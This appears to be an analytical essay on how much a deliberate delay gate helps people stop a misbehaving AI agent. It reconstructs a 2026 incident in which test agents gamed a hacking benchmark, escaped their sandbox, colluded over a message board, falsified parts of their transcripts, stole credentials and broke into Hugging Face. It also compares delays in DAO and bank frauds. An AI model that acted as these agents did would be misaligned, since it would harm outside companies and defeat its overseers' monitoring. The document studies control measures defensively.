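A gate that delays an agent may also delay the people trying to limit the damage. Suppose the payment company wants to move its remaining $22,000 to a safe account. If no manager is available to approve a transfer of the full amount, an employee has to send 22 payments of $1,000, and the last leaves three and a half hours after the first.

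In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres. Engineers had to go to the sites in person, and the security that protected the buildings and equipment from intruders slowed the repair.

Automatically written rules could cause similar trouble. One example rule in the AIR paper blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders. The rule would prevent a repeat of the leak that prompted it, but it might also block an agent trying to restore a user's lost files from a backup in one of those directories.

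In the earlier four-step example, a company that took 30 minutes to respond had a 0.685 probability of interrupting the agent. If the gate also delayed the company's staff by 15 minutes, the response would take 45 minutes and the probability would fall to 0.37. The gate would still be worth having, because the probability without it was zero, but it would lose almost half of its benefit.

The usual remedy is an emergency credential that lets responders skip the normal checks. But the gate wouldn't delay an agent that obtained this credential, so the company needs to keep it somewhere its agents can't reach, and any use should set off an alarm. A narrower exemption would be safer. The payment gate could allow large transfers to one safe account that the company had registered in advance, which would help the employee and be of little use to a misdirected agent.

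### What if nobody can stop the agent?

So far, the question has been how long it takes to stop an agent. In some cases the company can regain control only by accepting heavy losses, and in others it can't regain control at all. Extra time helps in both cases, but in different ways.

When a stop is possible but expensive, more time may allow a cheaper one. Suppose a company could rebuild every server within two hours for $200,000, or trace the agent's leftover processes within six hours for $10,000. If the harm is three hours away, only the rebuild is fast enough. A gate that adds four hours would leave time for the trace, saving $190,000 even if the company would have prevented the harm either way. An estimate based only on the probability of interruption would omit this saving.

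If an agent can't be stopped, the probability of neutralisation is zero, so effectiveness under the EASI formula is also zero, however long the delay. For example, the agent might be running on an outside server that the company can't locate and whose operator won't cooperate, which leaves the company with nowhere to send a stop order.

People can still use the time to prepare. They can warn those likely to be affected, disconnect vulnerable systems, make backups and change stolen passwords. Suppose an agent beyond the company's control has copied the passwords of 10,000 customers and will be able to use them in an hour. If the company can reset 2,000 accounts an hour, it protects 2,000 customers. Three more hours of delay would protect another 6,000. Each extra hour protects more people until all the resets are done, so there is no point at which an alarm suddenly becomes too late, unlike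 in the earlier examples.

The added time helps only if the company knows what the agent is likely to do and has a defence that works without stopping the agent. If it has neither, the delay only postpones the harm.

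## How was the available time used in the 2026 AI agent incidents?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates most of the important events to the minute. The report, Hugging Face's account and an outside investigation together let us work out how long each barrier held, when alarms went off and what people did next.

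The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test without direct internet access and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. Many agents looked for a way to cheat instead of giving up. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying it believes the entire intrusion was an attempt to cheat the test.

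### The alarms before the attack

The agents could use an internal service that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May, some had used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. An internal team noticed both around that time. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that this was one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

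At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

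Detection and much of the assessment had worked by then, and the failure was in the decision. The alarm was genuine, so OpenAI's later rule of pausing when in doubt would have required a pause if the alarm had counted as serious enough. OpenAI doesn't give the reasons for the June decision. A test of hacking ability produces traffic that looks like hacking, so the staff may have taken the traffic for normal behaviour.

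By letting the run continue, OpenAI avoided losing some test results but gave the agents time to extend their control. The agents first ran their own code on the package service at 04:55 on 29 June, at least 28 hours after the alarm. Late on 4 July, their activity overloaded the service and it went down. Responders restoring it found signs of the takeover and opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July. That day, about eight days after the first alarm, they took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

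Those eight days may also have weakened the next barrier, because an open route can train agents to look for another. The model responsible for most of the later attack was in training while the message board and the internet access were available. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of that training to 11 June. When OpenAI later reviewed its training records, it found that models had earned rewards for probing systems outside their tasks, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the runs that contributed to the model.

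### How much time did the new restrictions buy?

OpenAI brought a rebuilt package service online at 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. The new version removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable routes and accepted fewer types of request. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, 46 hours and 50 minutes later.

The restrictions don't account for all of that time, because OpenAI didn't resume its cyber evaluations until 7 July. The agents that later got past the restrictions weren't running for at least the first 22 hours and 44 minutes. Once testing resumed, they took at most 24 hours and 6 minutes to get through, and perhaps much less, since OpenAI gives no clock time for the restart. The pause in testing therefore accounts for at least about half of the 47 hours.

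The agents took another 76.5 hours to get from the internet to Hugging Face's internal data. The restrictions on the package service didn't cause this delay either, because the agents spent it finding credentials and working out how to attack Hugging Face, which they would have had to do anyway. But responders could have used these hours just as well as any that a gate had added.

The table shows how long remained at each point before Hugging Face's systems first leaked internal data.

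| Event | Time (UTC) | Time left before the first leak |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm goes off, and staff let the run continue | 27 June | More than 13 days |
| Responders open a security incident | 5 July, 19:50 | 5 days 9 hours |
| The restricted service comes online | 6 July, 01:16 | 5 days 3 hours |
| Agents reach the internet again | 8 July, 00:06 | 3 days 5 hours |
| Agents start a new message board | 8 July, 16:01 | 2 days 13 hours |
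| An agent shares 14 Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 19 hours |
| Hugging Face's systems first leak internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | None |
| OpenAI's next relevant alarm goes off | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours too late |

OpenAI's responders first used this time to fix the flaws they knew about, report one to the service's developer and get the tests running again. They didn't follow up on the message board. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response weren't aware of it at the time, or of how much the communication between agents mattered, even though the people who investigated the June alarm had already identified it. That finding apparently didn't reach the people who needed it a week later.

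Staff had enough time for a fairly slow response. When an alarm went off on 19 July, they began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes later. At that speed, an alarm as late as 23:04 on 10 July would have let them start before the leak. Blocking all new launches of the test took until some time on 20 July, so the full response may have taken up to 36 hours. Even if it did, an alarm as late as 16:41 on 9 July would have left enough time to finish before the leak. That was more than 40 hours after the agents got back onto the internet.

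No alarm went off at OpenAI during those 40 hours, so a longer delay would probably not have helped. The agents would have had to take another 199 hours for the alarm of 19 July to come before the leak. Even that might not have been enough, because the alarm concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. In EASI terms, the chance of detection was close to zero at every step of the route that mattered, so the probability of interruption would have stayed close to zero however long the steps took.

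### How did Hugging Face detect and end the intrusion?

Hugging Face had no warning from OpenAI and had to find the intruders itself. The company uses language models to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security records, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Several signals together revealed the intrusion. Staff then closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

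The company published its account on Thursday 16 July and wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", without giving an exact time. If that means Monday 13 July, detection took at least 43 hours from the first leak. The response would then have taken less than a day, since *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf says the intrusion ended on 13 July.

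The monitors may have had useful evidence earlier. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several layers of security produced signals that Hugging Face didn't connect or raise in severity during the attack. The first leak came early on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

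A faster alarm would have limited the harm even if it had come after the first leak. The agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 on Saturday, eleven and a half hours after that leak. They then took less than 13 hours to go from a single server process to administrator access across several clusters of machines. They downloaded private source code at 00:50 on Monday, 44 hours after the leak. A response completed within eleven hours of the leak would have come before the first command, and one completed within 44 hours would have prevented the download.

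Partial responses didn't stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The agents spent about two and a half days inside and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

It is also unclear how much the defenders' response helped end the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, a day before the intrusion ended. METR doesn't know why they stopped, and says the attack wound down afterwards. If the runs had reached their limits, Hugging Face faced a weaker attack by the time it responded, and the same response might have failed against agents that kept going.

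A safety gate also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face wanted to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which included real attack commands. The model providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It says the analysis then took hours, when such work would usually take days. It doesn't say how long the blocked requests delayed the analysis, but it recommends that other companies choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

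The publication dates overstate how long the companies took to detect the attack. Hugging Face told the public five days after the first leak, but it had found the intruders by 13 July at the latest, at most about three days after the leak. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, ten days after the leak, but its alarm had come two days earlier, about eight days after the leak.

### How many agents had to stop?

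Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading records of what the agents did and wrote. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

These numbers are approximate. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The investigators' data also omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity.

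The agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that others could learn from.

Sharing also made the attack much harder to stop. Agents posted credentials from Hugging Face's production systems on the message board 26 minutes after the first leak. Until then, stopping one agent might have ended the immediate threat, but afterwards hundreds of others could continue the attack from where it stopped. If responders had to find and stop 700 agents individually, at one a minute, they would need 11 hours and 40 minutes, and the remaining agents could keep sharing information in the meantime.

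A company would therefore do better to stop all the runs of a test with one order, or to shut the channel through which the agents communicate. OpenAI did both. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, and early on 20 July it disabled 311 repositories that agents were using for messages. It also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. If any had remained, another agent might have used it after the first runs ended.

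### How long did OpenAI take to stop everything?

The alarm at 12:03 on 19 July reported unusual use of accounts connected with the package service. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. The agents made considerable progress in the meantime:

- At 14:43, they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's storage service for them.
- At 15:59, they gained full control of an underlying machine.
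- At 16:48, an agent created an administrator account for the package service, which responders deleted just over eight hours later.
- At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved the task that OpenAI had actually set.

If the alarm had paged someone at once and they had met OpenAI's later 30-minute limit, they would have ordered a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. The break-in at Hugging Face had ended almost a week earlier, but the five extra hours of response time still did harm by letting the agents read the secrets.

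The time of day may explain some of the wait, since it was 05:03 on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The two earlier alarms also came on weekends, on Saturday 27 June and Sunday 5 July. OpenAI doesn't blame weekend staffing, and three alarms are too few to establish a pattern.

Working out what the alarm meant took even longer. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. By then, Hugging Face had called the FBI, according to Satter and colleagues.

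Responders began shutting down the tests on 19 July, before they saw any connection with Hugging Face. If they had waited for a full explanation, the agents could have kept working until at least the following day.

OpenAI also decided to shut down the whole family of models behind the attack. Staff reported this complete by 23 July. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, but on 29 July it found and stopped another, little-used version of the model that staff had missed. The shutdown therefore took about four days according to the first report, and about ten including the missed version.

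On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut off the research environment's access to outside networks and the package service. This closed the known routes for every model, including the one nobody had found yet, so those ten days don't show how long the agents could attack Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no harm from the leftover version. But if the company had relied on finding and stopping every copy, the attack might have been able to resume at any time until 29 July.

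### Would the newer monitoring have given enough warning?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, at least five hours before an agent shared the 14 credentials.

This is plausible because the agents left so much evidence. Within a few hours of the main message board's first message on the evening of 8 July, more than 50 agents had joined it and sent over a thousand messages. OpenAI also says the models were highly explicit in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the program that scored them. A monitor with an independent 5% chance of catching each of 50 agents would catch at least one 92% of the time, though that figure would be lower if the monitor had the same blind spot for all of them.

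However, the claim comes from OpenAI's own retrospective test. The company acknowledges that hindsight has helped it recognise the types of behaviour in this incident, so replaying the incident is about the easiest test the system could face. OpenAI doesn't identify the activity that would have triggered the page, or say how many false pages the same settings would have produced in an ordinary week. METR did not check the claim, because OpenAI's report was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

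It is also unclear what the monitor would have seen. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a separate record, in which case that separation was itself an important safeguard.

Even if the page had gone out on time, someone would still have had to act on it. OpenAI twice had more than a day's warning of trouble. Staff let the run continue after the June alarm, and they resumed testing within two days of the July outage. Neither alarm was about Hugging Face, and stopping one run in June would not have kept OpenAI from launching another in July. But the two cases show that staff may respond to an early alarm by doing nothing, or by making a repair that leaves the agents free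 to try again.

A day's notice would have been ample for people who were ready to stop the tests. Staff took less than a quarter of that time to begin the shutdown on 19 July. But the claim implies that OpenAI would have prevented the breach only if staff would have recognised the July activity as serious, unlike the activity in June. The newer rule on pausing makes that more likely.

Preventing the behaviour might help more than detecting it sooner. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. If that result holds, people would have to rush to stop an attack far less often. But OpenAI deliberately leaves out many safeguards when it tests how dangerous a model can be, so those tests would still need good monitoring.

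### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September, an agent broke out of its restrictions during an OpenAI training run. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but confusion over automatic stops let the run continue for another two and a half hours. The run therefore stopped at most about 2 hours and 45 minutes after the breakout.

In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet 281.5 hours before anyone began to stop them, about a hundred times as long as in September. In July, 98% of that time passed before the alarm that led to the shutdown, whereas in September at least 90% passed after the alarm. OpenAI had made detection so much faster that deciding to stop the run now took most of the time. If staff had stopped the September run within the half hour that the company allows, the agent would have had about 45 minutes.

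Incidents become known quickly when the monitor catches them, but may stay unknown for a long time when it misses them. A list of known incidents will therefore tend to make recent monitoring look better than it is.

The table compares the intervals in the four episodes.

| Episode | First harmful step to alarm | Alarm to first effective countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's package service, 26 June | 4 to 28 hours | About 8 days |
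| Agents get back onto the internet, 8 July | 11 days 12 hours | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | At least 43 hours, if the alarm came on Monday | Less than a day |
| An agent breaks its restrictions, 20 September | At most 15 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |

The value of an extra day of delay would have varied between incidents. In June it would probably have achieved nothing, because staff had seen the alarm and decided not to act. It would also have achieved nothing at OpenAI in early July, because no alarm was coming. At Hugging Face, an extra day before the agents downloaded the source code would have moved the download from Monday to early Tuesday. If the company detected and ended the intrusion on Monday, the agents would not have obtained that code. In September, even three extra hours before any serious harm would have given OpenAI enough time to stop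 the run, despite the confusion over who should do it.

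## What has happened in other fields when a deliberate delay was in place?

In the 2026 incidents, extra hours helped only when someone had seen an alarm and was ready to act on it. Banks, air forces and cryptocurrency projects have had the same problem with human opponents.

| Case | Time available | Who noticed | Who could have acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk vote, April 2022 | A little over 24 hours | The founders, who thought the proposals odd | The founders, who could pause the system | About $77 million stolen |
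| Synthetify vote, October 2023 | 7 days | Apparently nobody | The other voters | About $230,000 stolen |
| Bangladesh Bank theft, February 2016 | About 3 days from discovery until most of the money moved | Bangladesh Bank | The Manila bank holding the money | $81 million stolen |
| Ethiopian Airlines hijacking, February 2014 | The flight from southern Italy to Geneva | Ground control | The Italian and French air forces, since the Swiss were off duty | All 202 people unharmed |
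| Compound vote, July 2024 | Probably 2 days after the vote | Many of the voters | The proposers, who could withdraw | $24 million stayed where it was |

The delay was part of the rules in the three votes, but in the other two cases it was unplanned and came from a bank holiday and the length of a flight.

### Beanstalk's 24 hours

The three votes took place in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage shared money through software on a blockchain. People who own a DAO's tokens vote on proposals, and in many DAOs the software automatically carries out those that pass. The software also enforces any waiting period, so these waits are more like a gate on an AI agent than most delays in human affairs are.

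Beanstalk ran a digital currency that was meant to stay worth one dollar. Its rules let a two-thirds majority pass a proposal as an emergency measure, but only once 24 hours had gone by since it was submitted. On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted two proposals. At about 12:24 UTC the next day, the attacker forced them through and took about $77 million, according to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022). In *SoK*, a review of 28 incidents at decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) put the total damage at about $182 million. The $77 million figure leaves out Beanstalk's own currency.

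At a town hall later that day, Beanstalk's founders said these were the first proposals the development team hadn't known about beforehand. They found this strange but didn't pursue it, because both proposals looked like a $250,000 donation to Ukraine and they believed the voting system was secure. They already had the power to pause Beanstalk and switch off its voting, but they did both only after the theft.

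A closer look might not have told them much. Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, explain that nobody could read the harmful proposal's code during the wait, because the attacker hadn't yet put it on the blockchain. The attacker also had far too few votes until the last moment. They then borrowed about $1 billion, used it to get a majority, took the money and repaid the loan, all in one transaction, so nobody had time to respond to the clearest sign of an attack.

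Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* attributes the theft to the lack of a delay before execution, although Beanstalk had a one-day wait before the vote could take effect. In EASI terms, Beanstalk's delay came before an alarm was likely. Even a few hours between the vote and the payment would probably have helped more than another day before the vote, because the founders acted quickly once they understood what was happening.

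Beanstalk later put a group of seven people in charge of carrying out proposals, and five of them must agree. The group also checks whether each proposal does what its description claims (Beanstalk Farms, *Beanstalk Community Multisig*, 2022). A proposal now stays on hold until five people approve it, whereas under the old rule it could go ahead after 24 hours unless somebody intervened.

### The same delay, noticed and unnoticed

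The closest case to a controlled comparison is Build Finance, another DAO in Feichtinger and colleagues' review. On 9 February 2022, an attacker proposed a change that would have let them create new tokens. Members spotted it, urged one another to vote against it and defeated it. The attacker tried again the next day. This time nobody noticed, the proposal passed, and the attacker took about $470,000. The organisation and its members were the same on both days, so the outcomes probably differed because members noticed only the first proposal. This is only one pair of attempts, though, and the members may have relaxed because they had just won.

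The attacker at Synthetify first checked whether anyone was paying attention by submitting more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months. No one else voted on any of them. The attacker then submitted a harmful proposal, which stayed open for the full seven-day voting period and passed without opposition. The loss was about $230,000, according to a news report that Feichtinger and colleagues cite. The DAO had been inactive since the previous December, so the proposal would probably have passed even with a voting period of several weeks.

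Inattention is common even in active DAOs. Across the 26 that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, an average of only 5% of all tokens were used in recent votes. Any token holder can notice a bad proposal, but usually no one is responsible for looking for one.

Members of Indexed Finance did notice, but still nearly lost. In November 2023, a founder's appeal brought in just enough votes to defeat an attempt to take the DAO's remaining funds. Six days later, a second attacker bought enough tokens to outvote the members. Fearing such an attempt, the members had already submitted a proposal that would have locked the funds away permanently. They had submitted it a day before the attacker submitted his or her own, so it would have taken effect first. The attacker settled for about $10,000 and withdrew.

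The voting rules delayed the defenders as much as the attacker. If the members had waited until the second attack to start work on a defence, the attacker's proposal would have taken effect first. The members won because they used the time after the first attack to prepare for another. OpenAI's responders largely failed to do this between the June alarm and the July break-in.

### How Compound used its two days

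Compound is a DAO that runs a lending service. On 24 July 2024, a group called the Golden Boys proposed moving 499,000 of Compound's tokens, worth about $24 million, into its own investment scheme. *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack* reports that voting began on 25 July and that the proposal passed on 28 July with 51.84% of the vote, despite warnings from analysts. Critics called it an attack because a small group had bought many of the tokens it voted with. Members had also had warning from a previous attempt, which failed because too few people voted, according to Tally, a website for DAO votes.

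The money didn't move when the vote ended, because Compound holds approved proposals for a fixed period before carrying them out. Feichtinger and colleagues give this period as 172,800 blocks, which would be about 25 days, but they probably meant 172,800 seconds, which is exactly two days.

According to Unchained, opponents quickly drafted two defensive proposals, one of which would have added a further delay before proposals took effect. But the disputed proposal had taken four days to get through, so a new vote on the same schedule would have finished too late. The opponents seem to have depended on persuading the Golden Boys to withdraw. The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* reports that the group agreed in exchange for a new product that would pay token holders a return. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), the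 official record of the proposal, lists it as cancelled.

Compound therefore kept its $24 million in exchange for a concession. Without the delay, its members would have been negotiating to recover money they had already lost. The delay was also much better placed than Beanstalk's, because it began after everyone had seen the proposal, the votes and who had cast them.

It is less clear how much the result depended on the delay's length. If the Golden Boys had refused to negotiate, a two-day delay might have achieved nothing, while a week would have left time for another vote.

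### A holiday that stopped both sides

On Thursday 4 February 2016, thieves sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fraudulent orders to pay out money belonging to Bangladesh's central bank. According to a court filing quoted by The Daily Star, they did this after business hours at the start of the Bangladeshi weekend (Friday and Saturday) so that the transfers would go through before anyone discovered the theft.

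The New York Fed queried some of the orders in two messages dated the same day. Financial Advisor reports that Bangladesh Bank had few staff at work and a faulty printer, and didn't detect the fraud until Saturday. Its officials then called a number on the New York Fed's website but couldn't reach anyone. They also sent four emails and a fax.

By then, about $81 million had reached accounts at RCBC, a bank in Manila. The thieves had withdrawn $22.7 million on Friday, but the rest was still at RCBC, according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*. Late on Monday, Bangladesh Bank asked RCBC to freeze the accounts, but RCBC was closed for Chinese New Year. When it reopened on Tuesday, its settlements department received warnings of the fraud as early as 9:15, according to internal documents cited by Fortune (2016). Nearly $58 million left the accounts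 that morning.

More than 70% of the stolen money was still at RCBC when Bangladesh Bank discovered the theft, and it stayed there for about three more days. The holiday probably kept the thieves from moving it, but it also kept away the staff who could have frozen it. When both could act again on Tuesday morning, the thieves moved the money before staff froze it. By 2020, investigators had recovered only $15 million, according to PCIJ (2020), a Philippine news organisation.

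A company could make the same mistake with an AI agent. If a gate holds the agent's large payments until 09:00 on Monday, when the reviewers start work, the weekend adds no useful time. The hold should end some hours after the reviewers arrive.

### What did payment holds achieve?

In the Bangladesh Bank theft, the New York Fed paid out $101 million but stopped nearly $1 billion more, partly by luck. Das and Spicer report that the address of the RCBC branch included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. The match was a false alarm about sanctions, but it drew attention to the payments and helped stop them.

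RCBC also placed a hold, then lifted it at around 7:30 one evening. According to Fortune, the bank lifted it after the branch manager, Maia Deguito, told her superiors that the transactions were legitimate. When PCIJ published its report, she was the only person who had been convicted over the theft. Her lawyer said she had been naive and negligent at most, and that RCBC had been slow to act on the requests to stop payment.

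RCBC released the money on the word of someone who, whatever her intentions, was too close to the transactions to be a reliable check on them. The equivalent for an AI agent would be pausing it after an alarm and then letting it resume because it gave a plausible explanation.

We can't tell from these two holds how much fraud payment holds prevent in general. A bank would need to know how many of the payments it holds are fraudulent and how many of those it later releases. Suppose it holds $10 million of payments in a year, 5% by value are fraudulent, and customers persuade it to release half of those. The holds have then stopped $250,000 of fraud, not $10 million. The benefit is smaller still if some victims send the money through another bank.

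The effect of time-delay safes is also hard to measure. Such a safe opens only some minutes after an employee enters the code, so a robber has to wait at the scene or leave without the contents. Comparing a shop's robberies before and after it installs one can mislead, because owners are most likely to buy a safe after an unusually bad year. If a shop averages two robberies a year and its owner buys a safe after a year with five, we should expect a 60% fall the next year even if the safe does nothing. A fair test would compare shops that received the safes with similar shops that didn't, and check whether robbers had moved to the second group.

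### When the responders are off duty

On 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Rome locked the captain out of the cockpit and headed for Geneva. He told ground control about the hijacking himself, so nobody had to detect it. He landed at 6:02 a.m. and asked for asylum.

Italian and French fighters escorted the hijacked plane, but AIN's *Swiss Fighters Stay On Ground During Hijack* (2014) reports that Switzerland had none on alert because its air force operated only during office hours. Farhang and Grossklags (2017) say that it didn't operate before 8:00 on weekdays, at lunchtime or at weekends, while AVweb's *First Officer Hijacks Ethiopian 767, Swiss Air Force Stays Home* gives its hours as 8:30 to 5:00 on weekdays and attributes them to the budget. By either account, the air force started work about two hours or more after the plane landed.

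Farhang and Grossklags present this incident as a case of excessive reaction time. That fairly describes Swiss air defence, but nobody was hurt, and Swiss fighters would probably not have changed the outcome, because neighbouring countries had already sent escorts and the co-pilot wanted to land safely. The case is mainly a reason to hold some drills outside working hours.

### How far do these cases apply to AI agents?

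The votes are probably the best guide for a company designing a hold on an agent's actions. The action should be complete and readable when the wait begins, and the agent shouldn't be able to change it afterwards. At Beanstalk, people couldn't read the code during the wait. At Tornado Cash, another DAO, an attacker replaced the code after voters had approved it, according to Feichtinger and colleagues. A company would have the same weakness if it approved an agent's script that fetched its instructions only when it ran.

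The opponents in all these cases were human, which matters most where the defenders made a deal. The Golden Boys and the second Indexed Finance attacker both had something to gain by settling. An AI agent pursuing a task by harmful means may not want anything the company can offer, so Compound's success is weak evidence of what a two-day delay would achieve against one. An agent may not fear arrest either, so any deterrent effect of a time-delay safe may not apply to it.

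An agent could also test its reviewers' attention much faster than the Synthetify attacker, who spent two months finding out that nobody was looking. It could submit 20 harmless requests in a few minutes.

We also know about these cases because they became news, so we can't use them to estimate how often delays work. Suppose defenders stop 80 of 100 attacks. If 90% of the successful attacks become public but only 10% of the failed ones do, the public will hear of 18 successful attacks and 8 failed ones. Defenders would appear to stop 31% of attacks instead of 80%.

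Larger collections of incidents can have the same bias. Farhang and Grossklags examined a database of publicly disclosed data breaches, 150 of which had an exact discovery time. Discovery took 198 days on average, and the fastest took 10 hours. An eight-hour delay starting at the break-in would have ended before discovery in all 150 cases. But when defenders catch an intruder within minutes, there may be no breach to disclose, so the database probably leaves out many cases where a short delay was enough.

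A company can reduce this bias with its own agents by recording every action its gates hold, including those that reviewers stop without fuss.

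## How can the value of added time be estimated?

The value of a gate's delay is the harm it lets people prevent, minus the losses from work the gate delays or refuses. To estimate this in money, a company needs to know how often an agent will attempt the harm, how much each successful attempt would cost, and how likely people are to stop the agent with and without the extra time.

### From attempts to expected loss

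Security engineers usually start with the risk equation. Jaeger's *Engineered Surety Using the Risk Equation (EnSURE)* gives it as $R = P_a(1-P_e)C$, where $P_a$ is the likelihood of an attack, $P_e$ is the effectiveness of the system that defends against it and $C$ is the consequence. To see what time contributes, we have to break effectiveness into parts.

1. **Count the attempts.** Let $A$ be the expected number of attempts a year, including accidents. If a hundred agents pursue the same harm together, that is one attempt with a shorter route.
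2. **Price the loss.** Let $L$ be what the company loses if an attempt succeeds and keeps if someone interrupts it. Money that is gone before anyone could respond doesn't belong in $L$.
3. **Estimate the chance of an alarm.** Call this $a$.
4. **Estimate the chance that the response arrives in time.** If the alarm leaves $T$ minutes, this is $F(T)$, the share of responses that take $T$ minutes or less.
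5. **Estimate the chance that the response works.** This is the probability of neutralisation, $N$.

The expected loss per year is then

$$A L\,\bigl[1 - a\,F(T)\,N\bigr]$$

If a gate lengthens the time remaining from $T_0$ to $T_1$ and changes nothing else, the value of its delay is

$$V = A L a N\,\bigl[F(T_1) - F(T_0)\bigr] - K$$

where $K$ is the yearly cost of the work that the gate delays or refuses.

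$T_1 - T_0$ is often smaller than the gate's full delay, because time the agent spends before the alarm doesn't count. If the gate also makes an alarm more likely, the company should use the new alarm chance to calculate the loss with the gate. If the gate leaks on 5% of attempts, the company should multiply the fall in expected loss by 0.95.

### What is one more minute worth?

Differentiating the fall in expected loss gives the value of a small extension:

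$$\frac{d}{dT}\,\bigl[A L a N F(T)\bigr] = A L a N f(T)$$

Here $f(T)$ is the density of response times at $T$, roughly the share of responses that take between $T$ and $T+1$ minutes. An extra minute helps only those responses, because faster ones would have arrived in time anyway and slower ones still arrive too late.

When alarms can come at several steps, the company adds up their contributions. A minute added at step $k$ is worth

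$$A L N \sum_{i \le k} q_i\,f(T_i)$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that the first alarm comes at the start of step $i$ and $T_i$ is the time remaining then. A minute late in the route counts for every earlier alarm. In the earlier four-step example, with the figures used below, a minute added to the last step would be worth about $62,000 a year and a minute added to the first only about $1,800.

### A $10 million loss

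Suppose a company expects one attempt a year to cause harm that would cost it $10 million. Each attempt has a 0.5 chance of triggering an alarm, and a timely response has a 0.8 chance of working, so an unlimited delay could prevent at most $4 million of loss a year. A gate lengthens the time between the alarm and the harm from 30 minutes to 90.

Suppose also that response times are exponentially distributed with average $m$, so that $F(T) = 1 - e^{-T/m}$. The table shows what the extra hour is worth, before costs, for three values of $m$. The last two columns give the value of a minute at the start and end of that hour.

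| Average response | In time with 30 minutes | In time with 90 minutes | Value of the extra hour, per year | Per minute at 30 minutes | Per minute at 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99.3% | Almost 100% | $27,000 | $4,500 | Less than $1 |
| 60 minutes | 39% | 78% | $1.53 million | $40,400 | $14,900 |
| 10 hours | 5% | 14% | $362,000 | $6,300 | $5,700 |

The same gate is worth 57 times as much to the company with the one-hour response as to the one with the six-minute response.

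The estimate should also include the gate's costs. If the gate holds ten legitimate actions a day for an hour, costing $20 each, and wrongly refuses one a day, costing $100, the total is $109,500 a year. After these costs, the company with the one-hour response still gains about $1.4 million and the slow one about $250,000, but the fast one loses about $83,000. For the fast company, the delay is worth less than it costs, though the gate might still pay for itself in another way, such as by making the agent fail more often.

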